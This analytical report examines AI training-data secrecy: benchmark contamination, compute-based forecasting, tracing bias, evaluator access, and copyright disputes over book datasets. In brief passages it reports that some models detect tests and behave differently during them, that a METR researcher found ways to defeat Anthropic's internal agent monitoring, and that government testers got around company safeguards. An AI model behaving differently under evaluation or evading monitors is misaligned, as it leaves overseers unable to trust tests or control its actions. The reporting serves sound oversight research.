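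Readers can't determine how a model was trained from its test scores alone. A model might be good at mathematics because its training data included a lot of mathematics, or because of later reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributes gpt-oss's strength in mathematics to its ability to reason at great length before answering.

A published tokenizer gives readers some evidence about a model's training data. Developers often build one by repeatedly merging the most common pairs of characters or word pieces, so the order of the merges suggests roughly how common each language was in the text they used. But a developer can build a tokenizer from different text than it trains the model on, and OpenAI based its published gpt-oss tokenizer on an older one. The order of the merges also doesn't show which websites or books the text came from.

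The training method is harder still to recover. Anyone can inspect gpt-oss's parameters and read a detailed description of its architecture, but many different training procedures could have produced similar parameters. OpenAI names the software and chips it used for pretraining but doesn't give the learning rate, batch size or data order. For the reinforcement learning, it refers readers to the techniques behind o3, which it isn't known to have published in enough detail for anyone to repeat.

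## What can outsiders not check when training details are withheld?

Outsiders can often reproduce a developer's published benchmark score, but they can't check whether the model had already seen the questions, because they don't have the training data to compare with the test. Missing training details also make it harder to explain why a model improved, forecast what later models will do and find the cause of harmful behaviour.

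### Had the model seen the questions?

A model that has seen a test question during training may answer it from memory. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark. If it saw none of the questions during training, 80% is a fair estimate of how it would do on new questions of the same kind. But it would also score 80% if it had seen 40% of the questions and got 98% of those and only 68% of the others right (0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 68 = 80).

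Overlap between training and test data is often accidental. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways it happens. A developer may scrape a website where researchers posted the test. The test may draw on text that was already public, such as Wikipedia. Or the developer may store the questions people send to one model during testing and train the next model on them.

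BIG-bench's tasks include a canary string, a unique piece of text meant to help developers find the tasks and remove them from training data. Parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data, as OpenAI admitted when it dropped its results on the test. Readers had to rely on the company to look for this contamination and report it.

OpenAI's checks on other tests may have missed some contamination. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI claimed that its results on problems from Codeforces, the programming contest site, were not contaminated. Someone then showed on Twitter that GPT-4 solved all 10 of the pre-2021 problems they tried but none of the more recent ones. The sample is tiny, and the newer problems may have been harder, but memorisation is the most obvious explanation for such a large difference.

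Zhang and colleagues examined 30 models with results published before September 2024. Only nine came with enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Four had public training data, and the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, had an overlap analysis published by their developers. The 21 without enough information included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2. The standard was lenient, because Zhang and colleagues didn't judge the quality of each developer's method. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed overlap, not even IBM, the top scorer.

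Outsiders can look for signs that a model has memorised a benchmark. They can give it the benchmark's name and the start of a question, and see whether it completes the wording. They can also check whether it predicts a question's unusual words suspiciously well, or whether it has memorised the order of the questions. However, these methods may miss questions that appeared only a few times in the training data, and a developer can defeat them by training the model not to reproduce text it has seen. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the training data contained none of the benchmark's questions.

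Zhang and colleagues want developers to report the overlap between their training data and every public test on which they publish a score, much as statisticians report confidence intervals. Overlap is difficult to find even with access to the data, and a search for identical text would miss a reworded question. But the competitive argument for secrecy hardly applies here, because a developer could disclose, for example, that 12% of a test's questions appeared in its training data without naming its sources or revealing its data mixture.

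### Did scale, data or method cause the gain?

Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute raises a model's MMLU-Pro score by 0.79 in log-odds. Suppose a developer's new model scores 0.79 higher than its last one. The developer may have used ten times the compute, found a method ten times as efficient, or improved both by a factor of about 3.2. It may also have added training data that suited the test, or let the model reason for longer before answering. An outsider can't tell from the score how much each of these contributed.

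A compute figure would narrow the possible explanations. If the developer disclosed that it had only doubled its compute, readers could attribute about 0.24 of the 0.79 to scale and the remaining 0.55 to something else. But they still couldn't separate the effect of better data from that of a better method, because developers usually change both between releases.

To separate the effects of different training choices, someone has to train models that differ in only one respect. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) contrasts frontier releases with Pythia, a family of open models built for such research. Pythia's developers trained the models on data in a fixed order and saved many intermediate versions, so researchers can see how each model changed during training.

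Only a few companies could afford to repeat a frontier training run, even if the developer published the full recipe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and if the trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Other outsiders could still test parts of a published recipe on small models.

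The cause of a gain in AI capability matters for policy. A government can slow progress that comes mainly from scale by restricting chips, but this will do less to slow progress that comes from methods, and anyone who learns those methods will benefit.

### Forecasting from incomplete records

One way to forecast AI progress is to plot the abilities of past models against their training compute, fit a line and extend it to the compute that developers expect to have. This requires ability and compute figures for the same models. Costa checked how often both are public, using evidence up to 12 August 2026.

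He measured ability by time horizon, a figure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. The 62 systems in his sample divide as follows:

| | Compute estimate and time horizon | Time horizon only | Compute estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 19 | 1 |
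| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Only seven systems have both figures. Nineteen closed systems have no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample, so a trend line fitted to the seven mostly describes older systems.

Whether a compute figure is missing depends on who built the model and when, so the gaps may bias the forecast as well as make it less precise. Suppose that among older models, every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by eight. If a model has a one-hour horizon, a forecaster would predict an eight-hour horizon for a successor trained with ten times the compute. The true figure might be 20 hours if developers have since found better methods, or three hours if the older models benefited from easy improvements that have run out. Compute figures are missing for the recent models that would show which is right.

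If developers withhold training compute, outsiders can't estimate it from test scores and then use it to forecast test scores, because the forecast would be circular. They could rely on open-weight models instead, but that would assume that these models improve in the same way as closed ones, which may be false because open-weight developers often have smaller budgets.

Secrecy only partly explains what outsiders cannot check. None of the open-weight systems in the sample has a METR time horizon, although anyone with the weights and enough computing power could test them on long tasks. METR's measurements also make up 73% of the quantitative results that Costa collected, so a flaw in its method would affect most of the record. METR has also revised its test. For the seven systems it measured with both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold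 increase on the new one. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjusting for this would misjudge the speed of progress.

Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he chose the systems partly for their relevance to the analysis, so the proportions may not hold for all models. But the near-total split between open and closed systems is too strong to be a minor effect of how he chose the sample.

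Forecasters without compute figures can plot models' abilities against their release dates instead. Costa accepts that such forecasts can be useful. But they can't show what would happen if developers ran short of chips or agreed to smaller training runs, which a government considering limits on compute would most want to know.

### Finding the source of a harmful behaviour

Suppose testers find that a model suggests lower opening salaries to women than to men with the same qualifications. They can demonstrate this by changing only the name on a CV. The harder question is why it happens:

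- The model may have learned the pattern from web pages about pay.
- The people who rated its answers during fine-tuning may have preferred more cautious advice for women.
- An older model with the same bias may have written some of the training data.

If a model is biased, the developer might need to rebalance the web data, rewrite the instructions for raters or replace the synthetic examples, depending on the cause. To find the cause, an investigator would first search the training data and the raters' judgements, which an outsider can't do. The investigator would then retrain the model without the suspect material to see whether the bias disappeared.

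The EU's public summaries help somewhat with synthetic data. OpenAI named three earlier models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, so a researcher could check whether those models have the same bias. Charnock and colleagues likewise argue, in their framework for models that companies use internally, that disclosing how models are related makes it easier to trace behaviour across generations.

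Bengio and colleagues warn that when companies don't disclose their training data, researchers and auditors find it harder to assess how it affects a model's safety. They cite research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats or the ability to generate child sexual abuse material. Even with full access, though, researchers wouldn't always be able to explain a particular output, because what a model learns is spread across billions of parameters.

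Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information about data, including protecting intellectual property, staying competitive and keeping models secure, but they add that withholding it can hide problems such as training on unlicensed material. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, and reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI commented on it. The report describes how secrecy hinders researchers but makes no policy recommendations, including on how much companies should publish.

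### Is testing the model enough?

Developers can argue that outsiders don't need the training details because they can test the finished model. This is a strong argument for questions about what the model does. To find out whether a model will help someone attack a power station, a tester needs access to the model but doesn't need to know how many parameters it has.

Testing also largely solves the problem of overlap between training data and test questions, because researchers can write new questions after the model's knowledge cutoff or keep a test private. Neither method shows how much overlap inflated the developer's published score, but a customer may care more about how the model does on new questions. The next model may train on those questions, however, and replacing them makes it harder to compare models over time. With a private test, everyone else has to trust the organisation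 that wrote it.

Forecasters can measure time horizons by testing models, but they can't learn how much compute was used. Testing also can't separate the effects of scale, data and method. It can reveal a harmful behaviour, and sometimes which inputs trigger it, but not where in the training data the behaviour came from.

Testers can also use training details to decide what to look for. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A tester who knew that a developer had trained for warmth would have a reason to check for such errors, which standard benchmarks could easily miss.

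Some models can detect tests and behave differently during them, which makes a test that finds no problems less reassuring. Access to the training data wouldn't prevent this, but it would give evaluators evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test.

### What outside evaluators receive

A developer can protect its secrets and still allow some checks by giving training details privately to evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three degrees of disclosure about training data. They are particularly concerned with dual-use material, such as research on viruses, which has both legitimate and harmful uses.

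| Disclosure | What the evaluator learns about the training data |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Which topics and sources the developer excluded, which dual-use topics it included, and which subjects it covered in fine-tuning |
| Substantial | How much of the data is dual-use, how much of it got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and type of media |
| Comprehensive | The share of each category, how the developer selected or generated the data, and the results of controlled searches |

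Controlled searches could settle many questions about overlap. An evaluator could submit a benchmark's 1,000 questions, learn only how many appeared in the training data, and publish that number. Searches would also help trace a bias, although the evaluator would need to read some of the matching documents.

The proposal sets three levels, each combining this information with access to the model and time to test it. At the first level, evaluators can question the model and read its reasoning. At the second, they can also fine-tune it and see the probabilities it assigns to words. At the third, they can inspect its internal calculations. The second level is meant to match the state of the art, a step beyond best practice, yet it requires only minimal information about training data. Charnock and colleagues thought the risks of substantial disclosure were manageable, but they set this requirement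 low because no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more. They relied on public information, so a company may have shared more in confidence.

Evaluators have received more help with testing safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic told the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, how their safeguards worked and which weaknesses they already knew about. The government testers found new ways around the safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. OpenAI also told METR that METR's findings about a model didn't contradict the company's internal results. This provided some reassurance, but METR couldn't check the claim itself.

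Outside evaluators often have little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They could hardly have made much use of a detailed account of the training data in that time.

Secrecy about a model's design can also limit how well outsiders can test it. Word probabilities give evaluators more precise results from fewer attempts, but researchers have shown that they can also be used to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A developer that wants to hide those details therefore has a reason to withhold these probabilities from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms, which companies in other industries already use. Even with these measures, an evaluator who works for several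 developers could unintentionally pass on useful knowledge.

### Models that companies use internally

Outsiders know even less about the models developers use for their own research, including unreleased ones. These models may write code or generate data for the next training run, so an undetected fault could pass to later models. In their framework for internal models, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers report on the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance at least every 90 days.

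They weigh the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure. For example, they suggest that developers report how much of the computing power used to run models internally goes to sensitive work such as AI research, as a share of the total. Outsiders could take an increase as a warning that a company is automating more of its research, but publishing it could also reveal the company's strategy and push competitors to do the same. They therefore suggest that the public version could give a normalised figure, which would still show the trend.

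These reports would give forecasters some new information, but they wouldn't include the data mixture or the compute used in training. The most relevant item for tracing faults is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues list it among their four priorities.

They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports without access to the models. Some evaluators now have that access. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This access goes well beyond testing a product shortly before release, but there is no known public evidence that it included training data.

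Private access works best when an evaluator can publish a useful result, such as the amount of overlap or the likely source of a bias, without releasing the underlying data. It is much less useful for forecasting or explaining progress across the industry, because researchers need comparable figures from many companies. A regulator with confidential compute figures could make a better forecast than anyone else, but outsiders couldn't check it.

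## Does safety language cover commercial and legal motives?

Some critics accuse companies of citing safety to make commercial or legal decisions look responsible. This is hard to prove because it concerns what people inside a company were thinking. But outsiders can compare what companies publish with what each motive would lead them to publish, and court records have revealed facts about training data that OpenAI's technical reports left out.

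### The critics' case

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, responded to the GPT-4 report by accusing OpenAI of ignoring "the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while claiming to work for humanity's benefit, according to Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*. She had co-written the paper warning about undocumented training data that was at the centre of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google, so she probably meant documentation. On that view, describing the data is a safety measure, so a company can't sensibly cite safety as a reason to skip it.

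Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, wrote that OpenAI was "just protecting their place in the market" and that others with the resources could do everything it was doing. If so, secrecy about GPT-4 would do little for safety.

Schmidt also suspected a legal motive, because hiding the training data makes a company harder to sue. He was thinking of the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, an openly available dataset, so artists could check whether it included their pictures. Writers who suspected that GPT-4 was trained on their books had no such dataset to search.

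In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called OpenAI's check for test questions in the training data, which looked for matching strings of characters, "superficial and sloppy". They added that OpenAI's lack of transparency left open whether the training data contained test questions. This criticism holds whatever OpenAI's motives were, because the company took credit for exam scores without giving readers the means to check them.

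Kapoor also helped create the transparency index. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), its launch post on the newsletter he writes with Narayanan, pointed out that at least one developer already disclosed enough to earn the point on 82 of the 100 indicators. By the following year, the number was 96. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers also designed the indicators to avoid some of the usual conflicts with concerns about security, competitive advantage and misuse. If they succeeded, a company can't easily blame a low score on safety or competition.

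But the same disclosure can hurt one company much more than another. The index's top scorer in 2024 was BigCode, an open project scored together with Hugging Face and ServiceNow. It earned every available point for data, compute and other resources, but it had far fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI.

More recently, *On closed-door AI safety research* relayed claims by current and former employees of frontier companies that some safety research stays unpublished, partly because of worries about public relations. The post calls its evidence limited and anecdotal. It accepts that companies should withhold dangerous findings, but asks for a way to tell those cases from "unjustified hoarding". If the employees are right, companies sometimes hold back work that could make other developers' models safer, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

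### What the defenders can say

The claim that safety language hides other motives is weakest for competition, because OpenAI listed "the competitive landscape" first in the sentence explaining its omissions, and Sutskever told Vincent at the time that safety was the lesser reason. That sentence didn't mention copyright, so Schmidt's claim that safety language hides copyright concerns is harder to dismiss.

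Jess Whittlestone, who didn't work for OpenAI, thought its reasons for withholding details were good. Sutskever also defended the decision to MIT Technology Review. According to Vice, he told the magazine that safety "is a process" and that things get complicated whenever a model reaches new capabilities.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders sincerely believed openness could be dangerous. In 2018, before it had a popular product to protect, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would limit what it published, and the next year it held back GPT-2's weights. Losing control of a model was also a current worry when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, since Meta's first Llama model had leaked online only weeks earlier, as Vincent noted. But this evidence doesn't show that the belief led anyone to omit a parameter count.

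A defender can also argue that motives don't matter. If publishing an efficient training method would help a hostile state, the company is right to withhold it, even if it also profits. This is a good argument for withholding that method, but a company has to make the argument separately for each detail, and OpenAI gave the same two reasons for a whole list.

### Legal exposure

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records franker reasons from developers for withholding particular items than their technical reports give. Developers cited legal exposure when withholding information about training data, and trade secrets when withholding details of the model. This is unusually direct evidence that developers' reasons vary with what they omit, although the index gives these reasons only as examples and doesn't say which companies offered them.

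Between the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers' combined score for compute rose from 17% to 51% of the available points. Their score for data access, which measures whether outsiders can get the training data, fell from 20% to 7%. The 2024 report attributed the low data access score to legal risk, since the data might contain copyrighted, private or illegal material. The two editions covered different sets of companies, which may explain part of the changes.

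In 2023, Stanford CRFM asked developers to state which subjects they withhold information about and why. Only a few gave public explanations in the next edition. One of them, the German developer Aleph Alpha, said it couldn't give anyone access to its training data because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also warns that unclear copyright rules discourage developers from being open about their data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) says that legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data. It adds that some of the most transparent developers now publish most of their data instead of all of it, which lets them train on proprietary material too.

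### How a named source becomes evidence

An author who sues over training data has to allege that the company copied a particular book. If the company names a public dataset, the author can search it for the title. If the company mentions only "internet data", the author may have to rely on the model's output, such as a suspiciously detailed summary of the book, and hope that a court orders the company to hand over its records.

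Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama named Books3, a downloadable collection that included pirated books, as a source of training data. This disclosure helped Richard Kadrey and other authors sue Meta that July, and their complaint relied on the paper. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* that training Llama on their books was fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. He found that these authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

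In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note, so no jury decided what it owed. Alsup's distinction makes it riskier for a company to list its sources than to admit generally that it trained on books, because naming a pirate site would reveal how it obtained them.

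The potential damages are large and depend partly on the company's state of mind. Sidney Stein, the federal judge overseeing the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI, explained in *Opinion & Order* (2026) that wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce the damages to $200. At the higher rate, damages for 10,000 books would be $1.5 billion.

### The deleted book datasets

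Stein's ruling also describes where OpenAI got Books1 and Books2, the two datasets that the GPT-3 paper identified only as "internet-based". In 2018, an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis, a website that distributes them without permission. OpenAI made the two datasets from these books, used the datasets to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. It later recovered versions of both and gave them to the authors, who say the recovered versions are incomplete. Stein set out these facts as background to a dispute about evidence, and didn't decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

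*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025) alleges that OpenAI used the names Books1 and Books2 in public to hide the origin of the books, and that the company called the datasets LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally. The memorandum cites an earlier court order for the internal names. No court is known to have found that OpenAI chose the public names to mislead anyone.

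The two sides also disagree about the deletion. OpenAI first told the authors that it had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them "due to their non-use". The authors say that OpenAI was still using them at the time and that it has never deleted any other training dataset. OpenAI later tried to withdraw the letters that mentioned non-use.

The GPT-3 paper did not name the source of its two book collections, but it did report their sizes, 12 billion and 55 billion tokens. If a typical book runs to 100,000 tokens, that is about 670,000 books. Project Gutenberg, the best-known free library of public-domain books, has fewer than 100,000, so a suspicious author could infer that the rest probably included books still in copyright.

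In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes her view that they were "likely probative of willfulness". Stein set the order aside in February 2026. He held that OpenAI hadn't given up its right to keep legal advice confidential when it mentioned non-use or denied wilful infringement. Wang's remark is therefore a preliminary opinion about the messages' relevance.

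For the GPT-4 report, the timing of the deletion may matter most. One of OpenAI's lawyers testified that legal counsel took part in the decision to delete, and the company published the report about nine months later. OpenAI's lawyers were therefore probably thinking about copyright in training data by then. Sutskever's failure to answer Vincent's question about pirated material also looks more significant now, though he may not have known about the books. Stein's ruling doesn't connect the two datasets with GPT-4, and OpenAI says it stopped using them more than a year before the report came out.

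Vague wording hid the source only temporarily. The authors received the datasets through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant records. Secrecy about sources can discourage or delay a lawsuit, but it offers much less protection after the lawsuit begins.

### What each motive predicts

A company that withheld details purely for safety would publish the harmless ones. It would also release details of old models once better ones had surpassed them, and share the rest with experts in confidence. A company worried only about competitors would withhold its costs and methods, however harmless they were. A company worried only about lawsuits would mainly hide its data sources.

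| Detail | Safety motive | Commercial motive | Legal motive | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a current closed model | Publish | Withhold | Publish | Mostly withheld |
| Size of an overtaken closed model | Publish | Publish after a delay | Publish | OpenAI isn't known to have published GPT-4's |
| Size of an open-weight model | Publish | Publish, since the files show it | Publish | Published |
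| Training compute | Publish | Withhold | Publish | OpenAI withheld GPT-4's but gave the GPU time for gpt-oss-120b |
| Efficient training method | Withhold | Withhold | Publish | Varies; DeepSeek published GRPO |
| Data sources | Publish, except for dangerous material | Withhold some suppliers | Withhold | Mostly withheld, even for open-weight models |

Safety alone does not explain this record well. Companies withhold the sizes of closed models, although a criminal could do almost nothing with that information. OpenAI still has not published GPT-4's size after more than three years. The only new information it disclosed for the 2024 transparency index was about tools for detecting machine-written material.

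The prediction about experts is harder to test, because a company could brief them without telling anyone. Gizmodo reported OpenAI's claim that it shared some data with outside auditors, but Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than minimal information about its training data. Some developers told the index's researchers that they were much more open with customers than with the public. Companies don't choose customers for their expertise in safety, so this fits a fear of competitors or lawsuits better than a concern for safety. However, customers also need some details to use the product.

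Publishing an open-weight model's size is weak evidence of any motive, because anyone can count the parameters in the files. The GPU time for gpt-oss-120b is more informative because the files don't show it and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI evidently saw little danger in publishing that figure, but safety could still explain why it withholds the figure for more capable models. Competition could also explain this, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss away and had no profit margin on it to protect.

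Data sources for open-weight models are a better test of whether safety explains the omissions. Once a developer has released the weights, anyone can run and alter the model, so listing the main websites and book collections used to train it would add little danger. Yet OpenAI described the training text for gpt-oss only by broad subject, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls DeepSeek and Meta "quite opaque" despite their open releases. DeepSeek has explained training methods that its rivals can use but has disclosed less about its data. Competition may explain part of this, because a supplier's name or a good data filter has commercial value, but fear of lawsuits explains it more directly.

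GPT-3 is an even clearer case. OpenAI published most of the training details but was vague about two of the five data sources, both of which came from a pirate site. A legal motive fits this pattern closely, while safety and competition don't explain it well, since OpenAI disclosed other facts that were more useful to a rival. But the pattern alone can't rule out that the researchers used a convenient label without thinking about lawsuits.

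Pleias's A+ for its EU summary also fits a legal motive for omitting details, since its openly licensed and public-domain text carries little legal risk. But Pleias has less reason to fear competitors as well, because they can obtain the same text.

Schmidt may well be right that OpenAI had a legal motive for omitting details of the training data, but that motive can't explain the other omissions. An author who is suing OpenAI gains nothing from learning how many parameters GPT-4 has or how quickly the learning rate rose.

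Competition could explain the widest range of omissions, partly because it can explain disclosures too. It can account for OpenAI's silence about Astra's total compute, but also for its announcement of more than 100,000 GPUs, which might impress investors. OpenAI's secrecy and DeepSeek's publication could both be competitive as well, since DeepSeek's founder considers openness good for recruitment. Because a commercial motive could lead a company to disclose details or withhold them, an omission that fits this motive is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

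Competition also does not easily explain why GPT-4's size is still secret, because the figure lost most of its commercial value when the model was overtaken. Inertia may be enough to explain it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the need to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives was a serious practical barrier to disclosure at large companies. Few people would go to that trouble to publish the size of an old model.

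### When several motives lead to one omission

Suppose three people review a draft section on training data. A safety researcher is worried about the biology sources, a product manager about competitors, and a lawyer about lawsuits from authors. All three agree to cut the section, and the published report cites competition and safety. Both reasons are true, but the report omits the lawyer's concern, which might have been enough on its own to get the section cut.

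A company's lawyers have good reason to leave legal risk out of its stated reasons for omitting training details. If the company wrote that it was withholding its sources to avoid being sued, claimants would quote the sentence in court. So if a report doesn't mention legal risk, that is only weak evidence that nobody considered it.

Staff also disagree about how much to withhold. Miles Brundage, for example, objected to OpenAI's publication review. The explanation in a technical report may simply be the one that enough people were willing to approve.

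Companies' conduct can show whether a motive would have been enough to cause an omission, but not which motive people acted on, especially when two motives predict the same thing, as safety and competition do for an efficient training method. Internal messages might show the actual motive, but outsiders may never read them if lawyers took part in the decision. OpenAI told the authors that it didn't believe there were any "non-privileged reasons" for deleting the book datasets, meaning any it could give without revealing legal advice. The same confidentiality protects companies that have done nothing wrong, so readers can't treat OpenAI's use of it as an admission.
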